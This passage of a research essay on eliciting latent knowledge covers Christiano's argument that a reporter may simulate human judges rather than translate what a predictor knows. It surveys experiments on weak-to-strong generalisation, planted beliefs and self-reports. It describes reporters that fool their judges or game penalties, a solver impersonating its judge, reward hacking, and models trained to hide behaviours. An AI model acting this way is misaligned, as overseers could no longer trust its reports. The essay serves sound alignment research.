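To break this tie, researchers would add questions that an ordinary labeller gets wrong but a slower process, with more records and help from AI systems, gets right. A simulator of the ordinary labeller would fail on these, so only a simulator of the slower process could still compete with the translator. Christiano supposed that this simulator would require 2,000 bits rather than 1,000, giving the translator an advantage of 1,000 bits. He called the assumptions somewhat heroic and thought few of the details would last. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, written after further work with him on the idea, identifies many problems with it and ways to patch some of them.

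*Eliciting latent knowledge* measures complexity differently and reaches a similar result. The simulator has to contain a full model of human reasoning, but its size depends only on people, while the translator's rules get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. If a predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, for example, it takes a lot of translation to find out from it how many people are in a room. So although the translator looks simpler at first, the simulator is simpler for a large enough predictor.

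This gives some reason to be more hopeful about small targets. Magfrump's drug network outputs six numbers describing how ill a patient feels, which may be close to concepts doctors already use. Translating them could be easy if GPT-3 stores them in a similar form.

### A counterexample to better labels

The natural response is to find better labels than an onlooker's judgement. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of a few and exploits one of them. An observer checks for a few others, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe, but the operator labels it as gone. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this question wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so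 training should favour the translator.

The counterexample is a more careful simulator, a reporter that works out what a person with the observer's understanding would conclude after checking all hundred flaws. That person would find flaw 9, so the reporter matches the operator's labels on any trick a human operator could devise, except where the predictor misses the trick. The translator is wrong in those cases too, so the new labels no longer separate this reporter from the translator.

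Then the vault's AI finds a plan that no human operator would have found. It exploits a transistor effect that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The simulated person doesn't know about this effect, so they check for the hundred flaws, find none and report that the diamond is safe. The translator would report the theft, because the predictor had to represent the corrupted memory to predict the picture.

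In the drug example, having pharmacologists label the hard cases might only switch the model from simulating a lay reader to simulating a pharmacologist. That would be better for patients, but it would not reveal anything that pharmacologists couldn't have worked out themselves.

Christiano and colleagues then assume that debate and amplification work as well as anyone hopes, and still find a counterexample. AI assistants can teach the operator new science, but training may discover things about the world with less computation than any process that people can follow. The simulator would then answer as the best-taught human would. Learning the prior could avoid this problem by directly finding the Z that predicts best. But that Z might have no entry for "diamond", so people could use it to predict the video and still not know whether the diamond was there.

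Other proposals try to penalise the simulator for how it works. For instance, it says "yes" whenever the video looks normal, so researchers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this. The reporter could use the predictor's internal numbers as a random seed to pick one of the many situations that would fit the video, then describe that situation. Its answers would vary more, but they still wouldn't depend on where the diamond is.

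These stories show only that a method is not guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible network that defeats it, however unlikely that network is. They do this because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could stop working with little warning.

### Worst case or ordinary experience

Cotra's draft described this style of research as assuming "pessimal" generalisation. Yudkowsky thought that was a strange word for an assumption that accurately described "humanity's entire experience with ML to date". He made an exception for people who count a network as generalising when it gets one more example of the same kind right, rather than when it learns the concept a person would have.

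Cotra replied that she meant "worst-case" in a technical sense. If several generalisations fit the training data equally well, the assumption is that the network learns the one that is worst for people. This is still a worst-case assumption even if that outcome is very likely. She added that many alignment researchers would dispute that it is likely, pointing to cases where neural networks generalise much as people do. She hadn't found their arguments very compelling, but she was uncertain.

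Another reader thought that hardly anyone assumes the literal worst, since that would mean treating GPT-3 as a secret, sadistic superintelligence. Cotra agreed that the idea of assuming the worst was fuzzy. She had mainly been thinking of Christiano's method, which is to propose a procedure, look for a plausible way it could fail, and change the procedure to handle that failure.

Cotra and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Cotra was defending a definition, while Yudkowsky was making a claim, testable by experiment, about how often things go wrong.

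### An experiment on held-out knowledge

Christiano proposed such a test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). A model like GPT-3 that has read a great deal of English and French would be trained to answer questions in English about the grammar, word meanings, and tone of French sentences. The imagined trainers have a textbook and a dictionary, so they can check answers about grammar and meanings, but they can't tell whether a French sentence sounds angry. To imitate them, bilingual speakers would supply answers only about grammar and meanings during training. The model must use tone to predict French text, and the test is whether it would also answer questions about tone accurately. The bilingual speakers would mark those answers after training.

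He wanted only three to five groups, although networks usually generalise better from thousands. The real problem also has few steps, such as going from questions people can answer quickly to ones they can answer with care, and then to ones nobody gets right.

Christiano guessed that training only on the two groups of questions about grammar and meanings would fail, and that rewarding plausible answers in the third group would help. A trainer who knows no French can still reject "*en colère* means 'angry'" as an answer to a question about how the writer feels. A model that passes enough of these checks is giving either true answers or very convincing false ones. Since it has to answer truthfully about grammar and meanings, answering truthfully everywhere might be easiest to learn.

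A commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80 percent. They argued that training for plausible answers makes answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which could hide the problem. Christiano replied that strict enough checks leave only a few isolated ways of answering, one of which is to tell the truth. The commenter saw a continuous range instead, since a model could be coherent and still be wrong 5, 20 or 50 percent of the time. They added that a negative result would count against relying on generalisation but not against debate or amplification, where people check the steps.

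The result could also be hard to interpret. In another commenter's example, a model trained on correct answers about tone gives incoherent answers 10 percent of the time and coherent but wrong answers another 10 percent of the time. A model trained only for plausibility is incoherent just as often and gives coherent but wrong answers 17 percent of the time. The extra 7 percentage points might be bluffing, or the first model might have learned more about tone from its training. Christiano would tentatively have called this a negative result, but he was more interested in whether the gap shrinks as models grow.

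He also worried that the model might do well because the internet has many honest explanations of French sentences and few skilful bluffs about them. That advantage disappears once no human knows the answer. A fairer subject would be a system that had learned a game such as StarCraft without reading about it.

### Experiments since 2021

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a weak model in the place of the human trainers. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, mistakes included. GPT-4 could have learned to reproduce the mistakes, as a human simulator would, or to answer as well as it could. They measured the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

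$$\frac{\text{GPT-4 with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{GPT-4 with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on ordinary language tasks. If the weak model scores 60 percent and GPT-4 trained on correct labels scores 90, that means a score of 75. Adding a training term that rewards GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak model's labels, raised the recovery to nearly 80 percent, or a score of about 84. For predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the recovery was only about 10 percent, or a score of 63.

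So fine-tuning brought out some of the knowledge that the supervisor lacked, but it brought out the least on the task closest to judging what is helpful. Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the problem look easier than it would be with human supervisors. GPT-4's training text is full of human mistakes but contains little text written by small language models, so a human trainer's errors could be much easier for it to imitate than a small model's.

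To separate what a model knows from what it says, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations in truthful contexts and applied them where Bob appeared. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent when the questions were also harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging for reading the third row of the drug table from GPT-3's activations. But these models had been taught the right answers and given one conspicuous cue for when to answer wrongly, and a network that imitates people may have no such clear cue.

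Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without human labels and relied on consistency, much as Christiano had suggested for tone. Their method searches for a set of labels $y_i$ for questions $x_i$ in which the model finds each label easy to predict from all the others:

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled questions})$$

It also penalises logical contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced. On tests of mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness, this worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels. The model guessed an author's gender correctly from a blog post about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people.

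The last result comes closest to extracting an ability people don't have. However, people's beliefs about a subject can be as consistent as the truth. If most doctors hold the same mistaken view of the drug, labels based on that view would predict each other very well. The method also failed when the researchers wanted it to find their own arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model singled out that preference.

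Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, started with models that state things they believe to be false. The most effective remedies they tested involved fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. Neither requires the trainer to know the answer to the question being asked, so honesty seems to carry over to some extent. But a human simulator could pass such a test if it never compares what people would say with what the predictor represents.

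Two other experiments were less successful. In GENIES, even the best method barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver trained against a judge alone learned to impersonate that judge while its accuracy fell. Yudkowsky's description fits these two results quite well, but it is too bleak for the earlier ones. Knowledge seems to come out most readily when the model already has a clear representation of what the trainers want and the trainers' mistakes are hard to imitate. It is uncertain whether a medical rule that no one has noticed would meet either condition.

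### When fine-tuning missed GPT-3.5's chess

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability the model has. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) compared two versions of GPT-3.5. The version that continues text, when given the record of a game, made an illegal move about 0.1 percent of the time as White and 0.25 percent as Black. The chat version's results depended heavily on the prompt. It made illegal moves in about 5 percent of positions with the best prompt and a little over 25 percent with the worst, excluding prompts that often produced something other than a move.

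These differences compound over many moves. If errors were independent, a player with an illegal-move rate of 5 percent would have about a 13 percent chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one. The chance would be 90 percent at a rate of 0.25 percent, and about one in 100,000 at a rate of 25 percent.

The researchers wrote the prompts in two formats. One gave the whole game so far in a single block of standard notation, and the other split it into alternating chat messages with one move in each. They then fine-tuned the chat version of the model separately on each prompt to choose good moves. After fine-tuning, differences in wording among the single-block prompts largely stopped mattering, and the models trained on them mostly chose the same moves. The models trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves and did not settle on a common way of playing. The positions and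 training data were the same, so a researcher who tried only alternating messages would have underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve.

None of the fine-tuned models was as reliable as the version that continues text. This gap is weaker evidence of hidden ability, because training GPT-3.5 to chat may have damaged its ability to play chess rather than hidden it. The quality of the moves also differed less than their legality. With the best prompts, the chat version's legal moves were not clearly worse. However, the comparison excluded positions where any of the compared models had made an illegal move, and those were probably the hardest.

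The post originally drew a broader conclusion, and it got its present title at a commenter's request. The commenter pointed out that the researchers might not have trained long enough, that results can vary between runs, and that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small part of the network. GPT-3.5 had also probably seen an enormous number of games in standard notation, which could make other formats unusually hard for it. These are good objections to a general claim about fine-tuning, but they also strengthen the practical warning, because anyone trying to extract a rule could make the same mistakes without knowing it.

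Later work with another chat model supports the same conclusion. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play chess almost as well as the text-continuing GPT-3.5. The two most effective changes, neither of which teaches the model much chess, were to include three examples in the prompt and to have the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next.

If a researcher fine-tunes a language model to state the drug's rule and gets nonsense, she therefore shouldn't conclude that the model has no rule. She might have asked for a list of principles when the model could only predict outcomes patient by patient. Trying several formats and training settings, and repeating the runs, would make a failure more informative. But because the rule is undiscovered, she would have no equivalent of the better player used for comparison in chess. This is one reason to practise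 on planted models, where researchers know what the right result would be.

When a fine-tuned model succeeds, it can be unclear whether it already had the knowledge or learned it from the examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on chess positions paired with the best move, and it reached a rating of 1788 against the chess engine Stockfish. They call this professional level, though it is closer to the level of a good club player. Because the examples contained good chess, the rating doesn't show how much the model knew beforehand.

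The amount of training data can help answer this question. A judgement about which of two answers is better carries at most one bit of information, so 500 judgements carry at most 500 bits. Storing the 5,000 numbers in Magfrump's network at 8 bits each would take 40,000 bits. If fine-tuning on those 500 judgements produced an equally complex network that correctly predicted new patients' side effects, most of the network's information would have to come from what the language model had already learned or from the text of the questions, rather than from the judges. This argument is weaker for simpler rules, because 500 judgements are more than enough to teach a model that weak kidneys make the drug's effects worse.

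## How to test whether the recovered model is the intended one

Even if fine-tuning produces a rule about the drug that gives the right severity for nearly every patient on record, that rule may not be the intended model. Other rules could fit the same records just as well and disagree about other patients.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose the extracted rule and the intended one give different answers for 2 percent of patients, and the researcher checks the extracted rule against randomly chosen patients whose answers she knows. The probability that *n* checks all miss the difference is 0.98ⁿ, so she needs 149 checks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the rules differ for only one patient in 1,000, she needs 2,995. These numbers are enough only if a single wrong answer is conclusive. A real patient's nausea depends partly on chance, so she would need to check several patients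 for whom the rules disagree.

The calculation also assumes that her checks come from the same pool as the patients she cares about. If the rules differ only on D*, checks on D will never reveal the difference. Suppose the records cover 20,000 of the 32,768 kinds of patient that 15 yes-or-no facts allow, and a rule labels each kind as severe or mild. The other 12,768 kinds can be labelled in 2¹²⁷⁶⁸ ways, each giving a different rule that fits the records perfectly. Choosing among these rules requires something other than the records, such as the human judgement that Christiano proposed.

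Two small networks can agree on all 32,768 kinds of patient and still have completely different weights. The drug network's 227 hidden units can go in any order, which gives more than 10⁴³⁷ sets of weights that compute the same function. If the non-linear function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, as in many networks, there are infinitely many more, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function. A test can therefore identify at most the function, not the weights.

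Models with different causal assumptions can also make the same predictions. Records from ordinary clinics can't distinguish a model in which nausea leads to doctor's visits from one in which the visits cause nausea. The two models' predictions differ only when somebody changes the number of visits.

Correct answers can also hide faulty reasoning in a language model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) concluded this from studying how models handle a version of addition in which every sum is off by one. It recommends examining a model's internals as well as scoring its answers.

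### What counts as a learned world model

To look inside GPT-3 for the drug's rule, researchers need to know what would count as finding it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition based on this diagram:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} X & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & Z & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & Y \\ {\scriptstyle\alpha}\uparrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle g} & & \\ W & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi_1\;} & M & & \end{array}$$

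In the drug example, $W$ is the world of patients, and $\alpha$ is the process by which a patient comes to write a post, $X$. The lower layers of GPT-3, $f_1$, turn the post into activations, $Z$ (the Z of learning the prior is something else). The upper layers, $f_2$, turn those into a prediction of the next word, $Y$. $M$ is a simplified description of the patient, such as whether her kidneys are weak. A doctor can get that description by examining her, which is $\varphi_1$, and a researcher can try to get it from the activations with a probe, $g$. The activations contain the world model $M$ if both routes give the same result:

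$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

This condition would be trivial to satisfy if $g$ could be any function, because a researcher could pick any probe and define $\varphi_1$ as its output. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For example, the probe might have to be linear, and $\varphi_1$ might have to be a judgement that people can make and understand.

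Under this definition, good behaviour isn't enough to show that a program has a world model. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a look-up table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game. The Myhill-Nerode tests on taxi routes and Othello, by contrast, used only the models' outputs.

Two more conditions rule out cases in which the network contributes nothing. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function $h$ can compute it directly from the input, with $h = g \circ f_1$. If counting the word "dialysis" in a post identifies the same patients as the probe does, GPT-3's lower layers have added nothing. Tables of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear maps of gender and of countries and their capitals, so finding such a map in a language model doesn't show that the model computed it. Activations may also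 have far more dimensions than the input, and the extra dimensions alone may let a probe succeed. To test for this, the researcher can replace $f_1$ with a random function of the same size. If a probe does just as well on the random activations, training has contributed nothing the probe can detect.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function $h$ can recover it from the output, meaning that no simple $h$ satisfies $h \circ f_2 = g$. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to output whether a writer's kidneys were weak, finding that information one layer earlier would not be surprising.

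The last condition concerns use. Let $A$ be some aspect of the output that people care about, such as how severe the side effects are in the text GPT-3 goes on to write, and let $h$ now be the function that judges this from the text. The world model is *causal* if there is a function $\varphi_2$ from $M$ to $A$ for which

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

and $A$ actually varies. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that OpenAI trained in 2017 to continue Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed that neuron at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive ones.

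For the drug, $M$ would contain all 15 facts, and $\varphi_2$ would turn them into a severity, which is what magfrump's 5,000-parameter network is meant to do. The definition therefore makes the faithful sense of "recovered" exact, because it counts an extracted rule as faithful to GPT-3 if the rule can serve as $\varphi_2$.

In practice the equations will hold only approximately, and Li and colleagues don't specify how close the approximation must be. A network may use a world model for part of a task and crude shortcuts for the rest. Li and colleagues also suspect that general-purpose systems contain only *local* world models, which work in some subset of situations. A rule that governs how GPT-3 continues patients' posts, but not how it answers textbook questions, would be local, and that would be enough for the drug example. The definition also has the same main limitation as probes,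 because $\varphi_1$ usually depends on labels that people can supply.

### Planting a rule and trying to get it back

To test whether a method recovers the right rule, researchers train a language model on a rule they already know and see whether the method finds it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that reflected a hidden fact without stating it, then asked the models for the fact. In one task, each example gave the distance or direction between "City 50337" and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 is Paris, which can be worked out from thousands of the examples together but not from any single one.

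| What the researchers planted | What fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models could state |
|---|---|
| Five cities, through distances and directions | The right city 56 percent of the time |
| The bias of a coin, through single flips | Rarely the exact bias, but their answers distinguished 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
| 19 functions such as *x* + 14, through inputs and outputs | A correct definition of most simple functions, but often not of those that multiply and then add |
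| An unnamed mixture of two functions | The right pair more often than chance, but not reliably |
| Hidden values of 0 or 1, through whether sums were odd or even | The right value with 80 percent probability |

The training examples never included a question like "What does this function compute?", so the models had no practice at stating what they had learned. To check that the models weren't just guessing common answers, Treutlein and colleagues asked about one function and scored the reply against the definition of another. These scores were lower than the scores against the correct definitions. Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning in every task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both models attempted, and all eight GPT-4 models gave answers that distinguished the two coins.

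This is encouraging for extraction, because the models turned scattered evidence into a short statement that a person can check. But a function of one number is much simpler than a function of 15 facts, and the models already had trouble multiplying and adding. The mixture task is the most worrying, because it indicates that a language model can use a small model it can't reliably describe. The models reproduced the training data almost perfectly in that task but often couldn't identify the two functions behind it.

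A follow-up paper, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), suggests why models succeed at some of these tasks. In the city and function tasks, fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 12B often did little more than add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations. The paper's hypothesis is that the vector points the model towards a concept it already has. If so, learning that City 50337 is Paris doesn't require building a model of Paris. The drug's rule might combine 15 facts in a way that matches no existing concept, so such a vector wouldn't be enough.

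The way researchers train a rule into a model also affects whether the model can state it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of Gemma, which is the usual method, it almost never answered the questions about cities and functions correctly. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer worked much better, probably because the model then had less capacity to memorise the examples. A researcher who had tried only the usual method might have attributed the failures to the questions.

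### Recovering five weights from GPT-4o

The planted models most like the drug's come from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom always chose between two things of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five respects, such as ceiling height. Each respect had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character chose whichever option had the higher total:

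$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value for respect $i$, adjusted to a common scale. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without mentioning the weights. They then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each respect.

The test compares three sets of weights: the target weights, which the researchers tried to instil by fine-tuning; the learned weights, which best explain the fine-tuned model's choices between new options; and the reported weights, which the model states. For GPT-4o, the target and learned weights had a correlation of 0.84, so the fine-tuning instilled the target weights well but imperfectly. The learned weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights the fine-tuned model reported, and 0.10 with those reported by GPT-4o without the fine-tuning. For GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding correlations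 between learned and reported weights were 0.50 and −0.01.

A report that correctly describes the model's choices could look wrong when scored against the planted weights, because the model may have learned different ones. To test whether the report is faithful, researchers have to measure the weights the model actually uses.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. These are close to the best result for people describing their own choices, about 0.80, but still too low for a doctor. If the weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that about 77 percent of the reported weights had the right sign, and that all five signs were right for only about a quarter of the characters.

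### Checking that the planted rule took hold

If an extraction fails to return a planted rule, the extraction method may be at fault, or the planting may have failed. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for how deeply a model believes a planted fact. They measure whether the model uses the fact in tasks only distantly related to it, whether it still treats the fact as true when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

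One planted claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model used this belief in distant tasks, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven or to estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. To challenge the belief, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the belief over four turns.

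Researchers planted 24 false facts in language models, usually Llama 3.3 70B, by three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, and the second, mechanistic editing, made targeted changes to the weights. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

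Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompting made the model use the fact in distant tasks, but the model often gave the fact up when challenged. Synthetic documents produced beliefs that spread to distant tasks and usually survived the challenges. In a separate test with a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Synthetic documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

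Results from probing the network's internals depended on the probe. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to distinguish them, always testing on a topic left out of training. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Identifying a fact as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because generated documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have detected those words.

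For a practice run with the drug, this favours inventing a medicine, giving it a rule that contradicts nothing the model knows, and planting that rule by training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts supplied in a prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but long arguments still overturned these beliefs more easily than beliefs planted with synthetic documents. Researchers should also test the belief in the situations where they need it to affect the model's behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the tests by Slocum and colleagues to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Planting beliefs with documents did not prevent the broader misbehaviour that can follow from training on such hacks.

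*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this kind of test is circular, because checking whether a planted belief took hold requires essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model holds a belief. Planting a belief gives researchers a precise guess about what the model contains, but they still have to verify it by other means. This is easier for a rule about side effects than for beliefs in general, because they can check whether the model's predictions for individual patients follow the rule.

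### A test battery for the drug

Suppose the researcher invents a drug and decides that its side effects are severe when a patient has weak kidneys, takes a high dose and takes a second medicine. The other 12 facts about the patient don't matter. She fine-tunes a language model on thousands of patient records that follow this rule with some random variation. None of the training text states the rule. She then applies her extraction method and runs the following tests on the result. Once the method passes, she can use the same tests on a real drug.

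| Test | Sense of "recovered" it bears on | Result that would count against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out patients | Predictive | An ordinary statistical model does much better |
| Cases on which candidate rules disagree | Predictive, and true if the cases come from D* | A rival rule predicts them better |
| Changing the facts about patients | True | Outcomes don't change as the rule predicts |
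| Changing the facts in prompts | Faithful | The language model's predictions don't change as the rule predicts |
| Editing the language model | Faithful | The extracted rule stays the same |
| Repeating the extraction | None directly, though instability casts doubt on all three | Different runs produce different functions |
| Extracting from a model that never saw the data | Faithful | The same rule comes out |

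If the rule is right for 85 percent of 1,000 held-out patients, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so a rival whose true accuracy is 84 percent could easily score higher. Holding out whole clinics is better than holding out random patients, because a rule that relies on one clinic's habits will do badly on patients from the held-out clinics.

**Disputed cases.** Once the researcher has two candidate rules, she can run both on all 32,768 kinds of patient and look only at the kinds on which they differ. Suppose they differ for 2 percent of patients, and for those patients the first rule predicts an 80 percent chance of severe effects while the second predicts 30 percent. If the first rule is right and she starts with even odds, she needs about nine of these patients on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in its favor. She would need about 430 if she picked patients at random. Both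 rules may share a mistake, which this test would miss.

**Changed facts.** The planted rule predicts that weak kidneys matter only for patients who take both a high dose and the second medicine. The simpler rule "weak kidneys make side effects worse" predicts that they matter for everyone. Dose and second medicine can combine in four ways, and in three of them the rules disagree about the effect of changing the kidneys. To test whether a rule is faithful to the language model, she can write prompts for all four combinations, change only the kidneys in each, and see whether the model's predictions match the rule. To test whether the rule is true, she has to change something about patients, for example by lowering the dose in a trial. With the invented drug, she can instead run the program that generated the records.

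She can test the extraction by editing the language model. She can make ten copies and toss a coin for each to decide whether weak kidneys make the effects worse or milder in its training records. An extraction that ignores what is in the model has a one in 1,024 chance of getting the direction right in all ten copies. She should also make edits that shouldn't matter, such as training a copy on an unrelated medicine, and check that the extracted rule stays the same.

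Planting the rule with textbook passages would change both what the model represents about the drug and what it represents people as believing. A human simulator, which reports what a judge would believe, could then follow every edit and pass. She could separate the drug's effects from people's beliefs about them by training a copy on records in which weak kidneys make the effects worse, along with articles in which doctors insist that weak kidneys make the effects milder. If the copy's predictions for individual patients follow the records, a faithful extract should too. An extract that agrees with the doctors probably comes from a simulator.

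**Repeated extraction.** The extraction should be repeated with different random seeds, wordings and orders of the training examples. The runs' internals may look unrelated even if they have learned the same thing. Wang and colleagues found that repeated training on the same function gave steering vectors with little resemblance to one another, so the runs should be compared by how often their extracted rules give the same answer. If each run labels 95 percent of patients correctly as severe or mild, and their errors are independent, two runs will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of patients. Agreement of 82 percent would suggest an accuracy of about 90 percent. Higher agreement is a good sign only if the runs don't share a bias, and they can, as with GPT-4o-mini's stable but inaccurate table of music genres. Low agreement is more decisive, and the five incompatible laws of gravity in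 the orbit study were enough to show that something had gone wrong.

The researcher applies the same extraction, with the same judges and feedback, to a copy of the language model that never saw the patient records. If this also produces "weak kidneys make it worse", the rule may have come from general medical knowledge or from the judges rather than from the records. Plunkett and colleagues used untrained models for this purpose. For a real drug, the control could be an older language model whose training text ended before the drug went on sale, although it would probably be less capable.

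Another control tests whether the language model's own account reveals anything an outsider couldn't work out from its behaviour. Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, described it in an interview with Filan on AXRP. His team trained two models on the same data about the first one's behaviour, then compared how well they predicted that behaviour on new tasks. If the first model does better, it must have some access to itself that the data doesn't provide. According to Plunkett and colleagues, models predicted themselves better than other models could. In the drug example, the researcher would train a second language model on the first one's predictions for many patients and ask both for the rule. If the second states it equally well, the rule can still be faithful, but she didn't need the first model's self-report to find it.

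### Is a planted rule too easy to recover?

The main objection to this programme is that a rule planted by fine-tuning might be much easier to find than anything a language model learns in ordinary training. GPT-3 would have learned the drug's rule from a tiny fraction of its training text, mixed in with everything else.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models. The differences revealed what the fine-tuning had been about, even when the text being processed was unrelated to it. These traces were so strong that they obscured those of ordinary chatbot training. The paper concludes that such models are of limited use as realistic case studies. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) likewise cautions that secrets planted in a single round of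 fine-tuning may not resemble those that arise over several stages of training. If planting often just steers the model towards a concept it already has, recovery may amount to naming that concept.

Researchers can make the test harder by mixing in as much unrelated data as they can without erasing the planted rule, as the study of readable traces recommends. They can also vary how they plant it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in those trained on demonstrations, and extra training against disclosure made them even harder to find. Because the difficulty depends on the training, a method that works across the whole range deserves more trust than one that works only on the easiest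 models. Researchers could also plant the rule earlier in training, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) has started to compare beliefs from document fine-tuning with those that models acquire partway through their main training.

Planted rules may even be harder to recover in some ways. The probes that detected implausible planted facts seemed partly to treat them like hypothetical statements, which suggests that a model may store them differently from ordinary knowledge. Treutlein and colleagues note that ordinary training data is messier than theirs but more varied, which could help a model connect the evidence.

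Plunkett and colleagues gave the most direct reply by testing preferences they hadn't planted. They asked the models to choose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and worked out which weights the models used without any relevant fine-tuning. Training the models to report planted weights raised the correlation between the natural weights they reported and the ones they used from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. At least for simple preferences, a skill learned on planted weights carried over to natural ones. However, GPT-4o's training text contains many opinions about cereal, so the skill may not carry over to rules that nobody has written about.

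Even if planted rules are easier to recover than natural ones, failure on them is still informative. If the researcher has confirmed that the language model uses a planted three-fact rule, and her method can't recover it from thousands of clean records, the method is unlikely to recover a subtler rule from Reddit. Success is weaker evidence, so she would also want to test natural cases, for example by sandwiching on well-studied medicines.

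Side effects that doctors discovered after a language model's training ended would be a better test, because they are natural regularities and neither the model nor its judges could have read the answers. The researcher could collect 20 of these and pair each with a plausible side effect of the same drug that never appeared. Random guessing would pick the real side effect in at least 15 of the 20 pairs only about 2 percent of the time, so she could use 15 as the score the extracted rules must reach. She would also need pharmacologists to guess using only what people knew when the training ended. If they did as well as the rules, the language model might have been relying on ordinary medical knowledge, and the test would provide little evidence about hidden rules.
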